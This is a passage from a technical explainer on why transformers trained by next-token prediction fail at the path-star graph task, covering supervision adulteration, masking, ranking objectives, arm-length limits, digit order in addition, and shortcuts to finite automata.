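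Structured samples mostly stopped the decoder-only model from overfitting on graphs with three or more arms, but it still never learned the task from shuffled edges. The samples helped other kinds of model more. An encoder-decoder, which reads the problem statement in both directions and then writes the answer from left to right, is trained with ordinary teacher forcing. It succeeded in one of 11 runs with two arms and three of 11 with three arms. These few successes show that teacher forcing doesn't make the task unlearnable.

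In an encoder-only model, every token can draw on every other token, and the model is trained to fill in masked parts of the answer. With structured samples and more layers, it solved the task almost every time. Masked training can't be the only reason, because a model trained the same way but with a separate encoder for the problem statement succeeded in only 64% of runs with two arms, 9% with three, and none with more. Frydenlund suspects that the encoder-only model does better because its representation of the graph can depend on what it has computed about the answer, but he hasn't tested this.

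He also proved that transformers can represent a solution by writing programs that solve the task in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. His simplest programs trace the arms one edge at a time and need a number of layers that grows with $m$. A more complicated one needs only about $\log m$ layers but uses extra tokens to store intermediate results. One of the programs works for a decoder-only model.

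These proofs rule out the explanation that transformers can't express the algorithm. But like the chain rule, they show only that a solution exists, not that training will find it.

### Supervision adulteration

Frydenlund's 2025 experiments deal with overfitting more thoroughly. He generated new graphs throughout training, so that a model could not memorize a fixed set, and used only as many labels as the graph had nodes. He also put the query first. He trained 8-layer decoder-only models on 100 million examples each, using five random seeds for nearly every setting.

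None of this was enough to bring any model clearly above chance in any of 40 runs with arms of five or seven nodes, even on graphs with only nine nodes. (In one of these runs, the model also failed to learn the cheat.) Memorization therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Frydenlund attributes the failure to what he calls supervision adulteration, in which training supplies too much information and so spoils the useful part. He counts the target tokens, the revealed prefix and the edge list as supervision. None is harmful by itself, but the revealed prefix and the edge list together make the cheat possible.

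So far this is close to what Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, but Frydenlund disagrees with them about the remedy. He argues that the model needs subtasks, which are shorter versions of the same trace that it can learn before it attempts the whole, and that it doesn't need protection from the cheat.

### Why masking supplies subtasks

Masking is the obvious way to test this because it is a common training technique and keeps next-token prediction. During training, Frydenlund hid some tokens of the revealed prefix at random, replaced some with other nodes, or did both, while still requiring the model to predict the correct answer.

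Hiding the start of the answer works much like teacherless training, because the model has to find the later nodes by tracing back from the target. If the answer is 4 8 2 7 and training hides the 8, finding the 2 takes one backward lookup from the 7, which is also the first step in finding the 8. Masking therefore both blocks the cheat and gives the model subtasks to learn.

The subtasks are not always exact. If an earlier node is visible and only the node just before the target token is hidden, the model can follow two edges forwards from the visible node instead of tracing the arm backwards. Frydenlund doesn't know how much practice in one helps with the other.

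The masking in these runs was only partial, so the cheat still worked wherever the preceding token was visible. Even so, models learned the task in most runs with arms of five nodes. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a sequence. On graphs with five arms, an ordinary next-token model memorized its training data and did no better than chance on new graphs. Masked diffusion models did better than chance, but some runs succeeded while others stagnated.

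Masking does two things at once, so its success cannot show which one matters. Frydenlund's other changes are more informative because they leave the revealed prefix intact.

### Learning the task with the cheat intact

One of these changes adds a second objective. At each step $i$, the model still predicts the next node, but it must also rank all the nodes that remain in the arm, with nearer ones above more distant ones. If $\sigma_i[j]$ is the score that the model gives at step $i$ to the $j$-th node of the arm, the added loss is

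$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=i}^{m}\sum_{k=j+1}^{m}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\sigma_i[j] - \sigma_i[k])\bigr)$$

The model avoids a penalty only if each node scores at least 1 higher than every node after it in the arm. A similar term pushes the scores of all the arm's nodes above those of the rest of the vocabulary, and Frydenlund found this term crucial in early tests. The cheat still gives the next node, but ranking the more distant nodes requires following several edges. At the start of the answer, where the prefix reveals nothing about the arm, the model has to work out the order of the arm's nodes from the problem statement.

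The other changes keep ordinary next-token prediction and alter the problems instead:

- Frydenlund drew the target from anywhere on the arm during training, and tested with the last node as usual. If the target is the second node after the start, for instance, the model needs only one backward lookup to find the leading node.
- He mixed arms of different lengths in training, from two nodes up to a maximum.
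- He replaced most of the training graphs with "split trees", in which the path to the target forks. The model must write the side branch before it continues towards the target, so at each fork it has to work out which way the target lies. A fork is thus a small path-star problem with two arms, and the later forks are closer to the target. He still tested on path-star graphs, which made up a tenth of the training data.

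The table gives the percentage of runs in which models learned to write more than 95% of answers correctly. Each cell lists the results for $d$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order, with a dash where Frydenlund reports no experiment.

| Change | $m=5$ | $m=7$ | $m=9$ | $m=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | – |
| Edges of each arm in order, arms interleaved | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 60, 0, 0 | 40, 0, –, – | 0, 0, –, – |
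| Stretches of the prefix masked | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 80, 40, 20, 40 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – |
| Stretches masked or replaced | 80, 80, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60, 80, –, – | 20, 0, –, – |
| Ranking of future nodes | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 100, 60, 0 |
| Target drawn from anywhere on the arm | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | – | – |
| Split trees | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
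| Arms of mixed length, up to $m$ nodes | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – |

All the changes work on small graphs but work less well as the graphs grow. Ranking declines least. With five arms of 12 nodes, no run reached 95%, but all were well above chance and might have reached it with more training. With 15 nodes, ranking succeeded in three of five runs with two arms and in none with three. The figures for mixed lengths slightly overstate how well the method works, because Frydenlund also tested those models on mixed lengths, including very short arms.

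The mixed-length results are the strongest evidence against the idea that training must prevent the cheat. The cheat still predicts every node after the leading one in every training graph, yet the model also learns to predict the leading node. Variety alone doesn't explain this, because no run succeeded when Frydenlund varied the number of arms but kept their length at five nodes. Adding arms changes the number of options but gives the model no shorter traces to train on.

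Hu and colleagues, who proposed the Belief State Transformer as a way around the failure, had also tried drawing the target from anywhere on the arm, but their model did not learn the task. Frydenlund repeated the experiment in a set-up close to the original, with a fixed training set, 100 labels and the query last. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 in his own set-up, so a researcher who ran the experiment once could easily have concluded that drawing the target this way doesn't work.

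Frydenlund also had models write out the first and last node of each arm as a scratchpad (intermediate notes) before answering. The models learned to identify the first and last nodes and to sort one of the two groups. But even after writing an arm's first node correctly, they usually could not name its last node, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The model doesn't have to choose an arm here, because each node has exactly one partner. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from scattered edges, not planning.

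In another experiment, the scratchpad could list the correct arm's nodes in any order. Writing them backwards would have made the task trivial, but the models didn't learn to do this, so training doesn't necessarily find a procedure that looks simple to a person.

Frydenlund goes further and says that subtasks are necessary for learning the task, but his own results don't support this. When he interleaved the arms but kept each arm's edges in order, models learned graphs with five-node arms without any added subtasks. It seems more likely that a model can learn a short trace from the leading node alone if each step is easy enough, and needs subtasks once the steps become harder or more numerous. "Subtask" is also hard to define because, as Frydenlund acknowledges, the shorter problems don't have to match the original exactly. This creates some risk of calling anything that works a subtask.

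### Parity and sensitivity

None of this explains why the leading node is so hard to learn from a single target. In 2024, Frydenlund conjectured that the answer is too sensitive to one input token. Changing only the target, from 7 to 3, changes nearly the whole answer. Transformers are known to have trouble learning such functions.

The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit flips the answer. Frydenlund reports that Hu and colleagues showed how to write parity as a path-star task in which the model outputs only the leading node, so the task is at least as hard as parity.

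Such a construction could use two arms with one node each at every depth, called $A_1$ and $B_1$, then $A_2$ and $B_2$, and so on. Each bit determines the edges between one depth and the next, which connect $A$ to $A$ and $B$ to $B$ if the bit is 0 and cross if it is 1. The arm that ends in the last $A$ then begins with $A_1$ if the number of ones is even and with $B_1$ if it is odd. A model that can find the leading node in every such graph can therefore compute parity.

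This helps explain why long arms are hard, but it can't explain the failure on short ones. An arm of five nodes has only three links between the leading node and the target, which corresponds to the parity of three bits. A network could memorize all eight cases. At that size, the difficulty is more likely to be finding the right edges among shuffled random labels.

Frydenlund also found little support for the sensitivity conjecture. If sensitivity were the problem, naming several nodes of the arm in the query should help more than naming one, because the answer would no longer depend on a single token. Naming several did make small graphs learnable, but naming one node drawn from anywhere on the arm worked better. In the 2024 experiments, an encoder-only model that saw none of the answer during training also did nearly as well as one that saw parts of it. He doesn't rule out the conjecture,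 because the longer query may have added too much noise for a fair test.

### Arm length

If difficulty depends on the length of the trace, then training on graphs of varying depth should help, and a model should be able to learn a short enough arm without help.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Saparov and colleagues varied the depth of the training problems. They trained models to find the shortest path between two nodes in "balanced" graphs, where problems that need one step of lookahead are as common as problems that need many. Small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing out intermediate steps. Frydenlund attributes this to the shallow problems, which act as subtasks for the deeper ones, and notes that the cheat was still available.

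Saparov and colleagues did not test path-star graphs with decoder-only models, and they trained their best models on 883 million examples, nearly nine times as many as Frydenlund used. On graphs with more than about 40 nodes, fewer than 20% of their runs succeeded, and having the model write out its search step by step did not solve the problem.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested the other prediction. They trained each model on graphs of a single size to predict only the leading node, so no arm was revealed and the cheat was impossible. Their 8-layer transformer, trained from scratch, solved graphs with two to five arms of four nodes almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when the arms had five nodes. More layers, more attention heads and a wider network did not help.

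This result agrees with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present the two as a contrast. Xu and colleagues don't count the start node as part of an arm, so their depth 4 is an arm of five nodes, the shortest that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried. The earlier experiments therefore began just beyond the longest arms for which a small model can learn the leading node by itself.

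Larger models raise this limit only slightly. After training on the task, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o solved some graphs with arms of six nodes, but no trained model beat chance at seven. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, but with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off, it beat chance on graphs with arms of up to eight nodes.

These limits have more to do with what the models learn in training than with what they can compute. After Qwen 3-32B learned to solve arms of six nodes, it did better than chance on arms of nine, even though training directly on arms of seven had failed. Xu and colleagues also trained their small transformer to write out the backward trace, then gradually removed the written steps. Afterward, it could solve graphs with two arms of seven nodes without writing the steps out. The cheat plays no part in any of these experiments, so they support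 half of the lost-supervision argument, namely that beyond a certain length the leading node is too hard to learn from its own target.

### Graphs stored in the weights

The other half of the argument is that tracing an arm means composing many lookups, which becomes exponentially harder to learn as the arm grows. Nagarajan himself, with Shahriar Noroozizadeh and others, has since found a case where this doesn't hold.

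*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* trains a model to memorize one very large path-star graph. In some training examples, the model gets a node and must predict a neighbor, so that it stores every edge in its weights. In others, it gets the last node of an arm and must produce the whole arm from start to end. The second kind of example leaves out some arms, so the model learns their edges but never sees the full paths. The test uses only these arms.

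If the lost-supervision argument is right, the model should fail. Because it has memorized the edges, it can use the cheat for every node after the leading one. For the leading node, it must get from one end of the arm to the other in a single step. Yet both transformers and Mamba learned to find the held-out paths, even in massive graphs.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and their colleagues explain this by how the model stores the edges. On the usual view, each node $u$ has an essentially arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a separate matrix $W$ records which nodes are neighbors. The model scores $v$ as a neighbor of $u$ by computing

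$$\Phi(u)^{T} W\, \Phi(v)$$

This reveals only whether two nodes are adjacent, so finding the other end of an arm takes one lookup for each edge. The researchers found that the models instead arrange the vectors themselves so that

$$\Phi(u)^{T} \Phi(v)$$

reflects how far apart two nodes are, even if they never appeared together in training. The leading node of the right arm is then simply the one closest to the target, and the model can find it in one step.

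This result limits the lost-supervision argument without refuting it. The exponential difficulty comes from one way of representing the graph, not from the path-star problem itself. In the original task, every problem has a new graph with random labels, so the model can't build up such a map over many training steps and must work from the edge list. The result also depends on some help in training. The model had to memorize edges in both directions, at least for large graphs, and the most stable results came from adding extra "pause" tokens. Still, the result shows that the presence of a cheat and the number of steps in the intended algorithm aren't enough to conclude that a model will fail.

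### What would settle the question

Both sides can accept most of this. Models almost always learn the shortcut, and the later tokens then stop training them on the subtasks they need. Without that training, a small decoder-only model cannot learn to predict the leading node of a five-node arm from shuffled edges. Masked prefixes can provide the training, but so can shorter arms or other targets, even with the shortcut still available. The shortcut is a cause of the failure in the original set-up, because the later tokens were the only source of subtasks there, but it isn't sufficient to cause the failure when the model can learn the subtasks another way.

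Researchers disagree about how much this failure matters. Frydenlund considers the conjecture that it extends to more complex planning tasks unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because small changes to the path-star task make it learnable. Real training data usually mixes easy and hard problems, which supports his view. But he warns that symbolic tasks are at risk wherever earlier answer tokens reveal the next one, and that the problem may become more common as developers train models on reasoning tasks.

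He leaves open whether the cheat does any harm once a model has subtasks from another source. One could test this by training the same small model on arms of mixed length in three ways: on the leading node alone, on the whole answer with the prefix revealed, and on the whole answer with the prefix hidden. In all three cases, the model predicts the leading node from the problem statement, so its accuracy at that node is comparable. If the cheat interferes with learning, revealing the prefix should give worse results than training on the leading node alone. If the cheat only wastes supervision, those two should perform about equally, and hiding the prefix should give better results. If all three perform alike, the cheat is harmless once the data contains easier problems. The experiment would need many seeds because results vary so much between runs.

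Changing the graph to remove the cheat would be a less clean test. Huang and colleagues remove it by using a binary tree, where each step along the path is a new choice that the revealed nodes don't determine. But the choices near the target need only a short trace, so the tree also introduces subtasks.

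## Which symbolic tasks are at risk

In most correct answers, later tokens follow to some extent from earlier ones. The last line of a proof follows from the lines above it, and a model that has learned to derive it that way has learned something useful. Inferring tokens from the revealed prefix becomes dangerous when three conditions hold together:

1. Many answer tokens follow from the revealed prefix by a simple rule.
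2. At least one early token does not.
3. The simple rule does not help the model compute that early token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect failures more broadly, wherever a model has to plan a later token before an earlier one. The three conditions are narrower but implicit in their argument. The path-star task meets all three because the model can find every node except the leading one by following edges away from the start, but to find the leading node it has to work back from the target.

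Even together, the conditions don't guarantee failure. A model can learn the early token if that token is easy enough to learn by itself, or if the training data contains easier versions of the problem, as Frydenlund's did by mixing arms of different lengths.

### Removing one condition at a time

Writing the arm backwards removes the hard early token, and models then learn the path-star task almost perfectly.

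Huang and colleagues' binary tree removes the simple rule instead. Ordinary next-token training had stayed at chance on their path-star graphs, but on the tree it improved with more data and larger models. Models trained to predict several tokens ahead still did better in most settings, especially when they were small or had little data. The simple rule therefore can't be the only obstacle to next-token training on such tasks.

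The third condition fails when learning the simple rule also helps the model learn to predict the hard token. This seems to happen when a model memorizes one large path-star graph in its weights, as in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Storing the edges in the weights also makes the leading node easy to find. Formally, this task looks just like the version with the graph in the prompt. So whether a rule helps depends on how the network represents the problem, which makes this condition the hardest to check in advance.

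### When following from the prefix is harmless

In a well-ordered chain of thought, each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, and that rule is the intended algorithm, so learning it is not a shortcut. The model never has to produce a token that depends on work it has not yet written. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that their result is compatible with theoretical work by Malach and by Wies and colleagues showing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable by next-token prediction when the intermediate steps come before the answer.

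In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this with addition. For 128 + 367, their simpler scratchpad lists the digit and the carry for each column, starting from the right (5 carry 1, then 9 carry 0, then 4 carry 0), and then gives 495. A small transformer trained on these scratchpads reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples. With a more detailed scratchpad, it needed 1,000.

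Written steps help only if they come in a workable order, as the same researchers found with subtraction. In one version, the model subtracted column by column and corrected for a negative result at the end. In another, it first had to state which number was larger, then subtract the smaller one from it. The second version did considerably worse, mostly because the model got the initial comparison wrong, though the later steps were correct. This looks like a small version of the path-star failure, in which one early token is wrong and the rest of the output is correct. But comparing two whole numbers may simply be harder than subtracting single digits, whether or not the later steps absorb any supervision.

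By the same reasoning, a training set that puts the answer before the working is riskier than one that puts the working first, even though both contain the same tokens.

### Addition from the left and from the right

Addition shows how much the order of the answer can matter. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the two digits in column $i$, and $c_i$ the carry that arrives from the column to its right, with $c_0 = 0$. The answer digit $s_i$ and the carry into the next column are

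$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Take 995 + 7 = 1002. The units sum to 12, and the tens and hundreds both sum to 9.

If the model writes the answer from the right, each digit needs one carry step. In the units column, it writes 2 and carries 1. In the tens column, 9 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1, and it does the same in the hundreds column. The last digit is the remaining carry, 1. The answer doesn't contain the carries, but the model can recover each one from the previous column and the digit it has just written. For example, if a column's digits sum to 9 and its answer digit is 0, that column must have received a carry and passed one on.

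When the answer to 995 + 7 is written from left to right as 1002, the first digit depends on the whole carry chain. The hundreds and tens each sum to 9, so each column produces a carry only if it receives one, and the chain starts only if the units produce a carry. If the second number were 4 instead of 7, the answer in the same four-digit format would be 0999, which differs from 1002 in every digit.

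Once training reveals the first 1, the other digits are easy to work out. The hundreds sum to 9, so they must have received a carry from the tens, and their digit is 0. The tens also sum to 9, so they must have received a carry too, and their digit is also 0. The final 2 doesn't depend on a carry. This rule infers the carries from left to right, but finding the first digit requires working them out from right to left. The sum therefore meets all three conditions.

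When a model writes a sum from the left, the digits already revealed usually don't settle the next carry. In 347 + 285 = 632, the tens sum to 12, so they pass on a carry regardless of the units. The revealed 6 confirms that carry but doesn't show whether the tens receive one, so the model still has to look at the units to write the 3. A revealed digit settles the next carry only if the next column sums to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Long carry chains are rare for the same reason. Addition from the left is therefore a mild case, because the later digits still give the model practice in looking one column ahead.

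### Experiments with reversed digits

Reversing the answer's digits was an established remedy for this problem before the path-star work. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add two numbers of up to three digits. With the answer's digits in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits reversed, the model went from failing to near-perfect accuracy somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

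They attribute the difference to the complexity of what the model must learn. An algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, whereas one that begins with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. This explanation does not involve the revealed prefix. The plateau is also far above chance accuracy, where path-star models stay, as expected if only a minority of sums are hard.

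In an appendix, Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether Clever Hans cheating also affects addition. They trained a small transformer on three-digit addition in three ways: with the answer in the usual order, with the answer reversed, and with teacherless training in the usual order. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training and slightly more than reversal. They take this as a hint that some form of the cheating occurs on addition tasks too.

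They find it difficult to say what the cheat would be. One possibility they suggest is that when a model adds two single digits, a leading 1 makes a small second digit more likely. That is true, but a model that can add the two digits doesn't need this clue. The rule for columns that sum to 9 is exact and seems a better candidate, though it applies to only a tenth of columns. Hiding the prefix also changes the training task in other ways, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the lost-supervision argument.

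More recent results complicate the case for reversal. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the same size as Lee's to add four numbers of up to three digits. The model converged faster with the usual digit order than with the reversed one, and in both orders it learned the highest digit first and the units digit last.

The proposed explanation is that a model first learns the strongest correlations in the training data. When four numbers are added, a large leading digit in any one of them makes a large total more likely, so the model can start to predict the total's leading digit from partial information. The units digit of one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the total unless the model also uses the other three units digits.

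To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each reversed answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. This digit comes last in the reversed order, and the correct units digit doesn't depend on it. Yet the model failed to learn the lower digits, and most stayed near chance after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when they kept the correct thousands digit but excluded it from the loss, so noisy targets can't be the main reason.

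Adding up one column is easy for a person, but in this set-up the network could not learn it without first learning about the higher digits. A rule can absorb supervision or make a reversed answer easy only if it is simple for the network, not just for a person. The two sets of experiments differ in how many numbers the model adds and how the researchers sampled them, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

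### Other symbolic tasks

This table provisionally classifies other tasks using the same conditions. All rows except the last two are inferences. Those two draw on experiments with the tasks themselves, but the experiments do not isolate the cheat.

| Task and order of the answer | What follows from the prefix | What does not | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, states in order | Every state | Nothing | Low |
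| State tracking, last state first | Every state after the first one written | The final state | High |
| Maze, from the entrance | Moves along corridors | Choices at junctions | Higher with long corridors and few junctions |
| Logic puzzle, cells in a fixed order | Many of the late cells | Early cells | Moderate |
| Countdown | Results of operations, often the last operation | The first operation | Moderate |
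| Boolean satisfiability | Many of the late variables | Early variables | Moderate to high |

In state tracking, the model applies a list of updates one after another. Parity is a simple example. For the bits 0 1 1 1, the running count of ones is even, odd, even and odd, written as 0 1 0 1. In this order, each token needs only the previous one and the next bit, so the local rule is the intended algorithm. If the model must write the same states backwards, as 1 0 1 0, the first token is the parity of the whole string, and each later token follows by undoing one update. Undoing updates can't produce the first token, because it requires already knowing the final state. If the model writes only the final state, there is no revealed prefix to exploit, and any shortcut has to come from the problem statement.

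Mazes with long corridors resemble path-star graphs, because each move along a corridor follows from the one before and only the junctions require planning. A maze with many junctions is more like Huang's binary tree, and the model can learn from the easier problems at its last junctions. Writing the route backwards may not help much, because a maze can have dead ends in both directions.

A model that fills in a Sudoku or similar logic puzzle row by row may need a long chain of deductions for the first cell, some of them about cells it has not yet written. Near the end of a row, it can find the missing number by elimination. But elimination is also a valid solving step, so practicing it may help with the early cells. A safer training set would list the cells in the order a solver can deduce them.

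In Countdown, the task is to reach a target by combining given numbers with arithmetic. To reach 26 from 2, 5, 7 and 9, a model might write 9 − 5 = 4, then 4 × 7 = 28, then 28 − 2 = 26. The results 4, 28 and 26 follow from the operations by arithmetic, and the last operation is easy to find once only 28 and 2 are left. The first operation is much harder to choose, because the model has to know that the remaining numbers can still reach 26. The later choices are shorter versions of the same search, so the model gets some useful practice even when it is shown the earlier steps.

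Solving a Boolean satisfiability problem means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. In the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", if the revealed prefix makes $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true, then $x_3$ must be true. The model can often fill in the remaining variables this way once many have been revealed, but it may have to search through many combinations to find the early ones.

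Huang and colleagues say that both Countdown and satisfiability require the model to compute the full solution before its first token. That claim is too strong for instances with several solutions, where more than one first token can be correct. They found that training models to predict several tokens ahead helped slightly on Countdown and greatly on satisfiability. This result fits the classification, but it doesn't show that the cheat caused the failures. The same training also helped their models on the binary tree, where there is no cheat. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all instances, so the early tokens can be hard however a model is trained.

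### How far the results carry over to large models

Most of these experiments used small transformers trained from scratch. The most direct evidence on larger models comes from the April 2026 experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which models predicted only the leading node. In their count, an arm of six nodes takes five planning steps. Because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer arms, they convert accuracy to a skill score,

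$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/d}{1 - 1/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of arms. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms and counted a depth as reached if a model clearly beat chance for at least one of these.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Steps discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
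| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen 3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but learned to handle only two more steps. Size helped more with handling additional arms. The small transformer could not learn graphs with ten arms even at three steps, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly.

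Most of the trained models could execute more steps than they could discover. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit for the best models, although one passage in their paper implies nine for GPT-4o. In many of their errors on longer arms, the trained models found the correct arm but didn't trace it all the way back, so they answered with a node too far from the start. This was true of 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

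The exact limits are uncertain. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four and five arms but stayed at chance on those with two, three and ten. GPT-4o learned all of these except the graphs with four arms. Nothing obvious about the graphs explains this pattern, so randomness in training probably plays a part. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples, though Xu and colleagues report that more data did not overcome the limit in the open models.

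Whether GPT-5.4 fails also depends on how strict the test is. Without worked examples, it had an average skill of 0.19 at six steps, which Xu and colleagues count as a failure. They tested each number of arms separately, with 100 problems each, and required a result that guessing would produce at most once in 100,000 tries. Across all 500 problems, the model scored well above chance, so its ability seems to decline gradually as steps are added rather than stop at a fixed step.

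All these limits apply to planning without written reasoning, so the result for GPT-5.4 doesn't show how well it solves such graphs in normal use. Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write out the path from the target back to the leading node. After only about 20 updates, the models solved 20-step graphs, the longest tested, with a skill of at least 0.99. A large model that writes its reasoning in a suitable order can therefore avoid the limit on this task. Xu and colleagues see this as an argument for monitoring models' written reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply without writing has to put its plan where an overseer can read it.

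This does not establish that large models learn to find a suitable order on their own, since the researchers supplied the backward trace. It also leaves open whether the Clever Hans cheat harms large models, because they were never given a revealed arm in the tests without written reasoning. Large models do share the small models' difficulty in learning a long trace from a single target.

Ordinary text also contains short lookahead tasks, and large models learn some of them. To write "an accountant", a model has to choose the noun before it writes the article. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested models on choices between "a" and "an" and between "is" and "are". Small models could not plan ahead, though they could do the rest of the task. Given the correct article, models generally produced the expected noun more than 60% of the time. The small models resemble the path-star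 models that continue correctly once they have the leading node. Larger models do better, so next-token training on varied text does not prevent a model from learning to look a word ahead.

Longer plans are harder to find, even inside a written chain of thought. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state. For the next two positions, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Predictions reached much further only on tasks with regular solutions, such as parity. These predictions are an imperfect measure of planning because a regular chain of thought is easy to predict anyway and because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, they show only what the model is about to write, which may be a bad plan.

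Addition is a more concrete example of limited lookahead in pretrained models. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tests Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, and proposes that they look only one column to the right when they estimate a carry. This is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293 right, because the tens sum to 13. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units column, and looking one column ahead can't determine it.

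Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten, so about 95% is a better estimate, and the overall match is less exact than it looks. The breakdown by type of sum is stronger evidence. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the tens summed to 9, whether or not a carry arrived from the units, and did well on the other sums. While the models were writing the first digit, the researchers could also recover the answer's tens digit from the models' internal states much more reliably than its units digit.

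The models apply this rule to the problem statement alone, and it works for most sums. It is not a Clever Hans cheat, because the models have no earlier answer digits to exploit when they predict the first digit.

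## Shortcuts computed from the problem statement alone

The one-column carry rule that Baeumel and colleagues found can be computed from the problem statement alone, whereas the Clever Hans cheat needs a revealed prefix. Shortcuts like this rule can arise on any task, even one where the model produces only a final answer.

Researchers use "shortcut" in two senses. A computational shortcut gives the correct answer for every input in fewer sequential steps than the obvious procedure, for example by multiplying 50 by 101 to add the numbers from 1 to 100. A statistical shortcut, the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe, works only on data that resembles the training data. A student uses one when they mark the long statements on a true-or-false test as true because they have noticed that such statements usually are.

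### Sequential work done in parallel

The computational kind is the subject of Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it has just read. If $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the $t$-th symbol and $\delta$ is the machine's rule, then

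$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Computing parity requires two states, even and odd, where a 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Updating the state one symbol at a time takes $T$ steps for a string of $T$ symbols, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than $T$, and each layer processes all positions at once. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that outputs the correct states and whose depth grows more slowly than $T$.

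One way to build such a network is to combine the symbols' effects before applying them to any state. In the string 0 1 1 1, the effects are keep, flip, flip, flip. The first pair combines to flip and the second pair to keep. Those two results combine to flip, so the string takes the machine from even to odd in two rounds instead of four steps. Each round halves the number of effects, so 100 symbols need 7 rounds and 1,000 symbols need 10. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every finite automaton, with depth proportional to $\log T$ and width that depends only on the number of states.

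Many automata need less depth than that. For example, a single transformer layer can compute parity. Attention counts the ones up to each position, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 for the string above. The feed-forward part of the layer then turns each count into its remainder after division by 2, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. This always works if the layer maps every count to the right remainder, although it never steps through the automaton's states.

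Liu and colleagues use the Krohn-Rhodes theorem to find out which other automata have constant-depth shortcuts. The theorem splits an automaton into simpler parts, much as a whole number splits into primes. For automata that meet a technical condition called solvability, the parts are counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A transformer can then handle strings of any length at a depth that depends only on the number of states. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects as the input rearranges them is not solvable. For such automata, a constant-depth shortcut of reasonable width and precision exists only if the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal, which is widely thought to be false but has not been settled.

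These proofs concern what a transformer can represent. To test what transformers learn in training, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The input was a random string of 100 symbols, and the model had to output the automaton's state at every position without being given any earlier states. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. The models were trained on at most a million of at least $2^{100}$ possible strings, so they can't have memorized the answers. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

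Parity is usually hard for transformers, but these models probably learned it because they had a target at every position. Each string therefore also contained the parity of its first bit, its first two bits and so on. Subtasks of this kind made the path-star task learnable in Frydenlund's work. When Liu and colleagues randomly hid labels for the automaton with five objects, transformers could fail to learn it once the labels became sparse, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a state symbol by symbol, still learned it.

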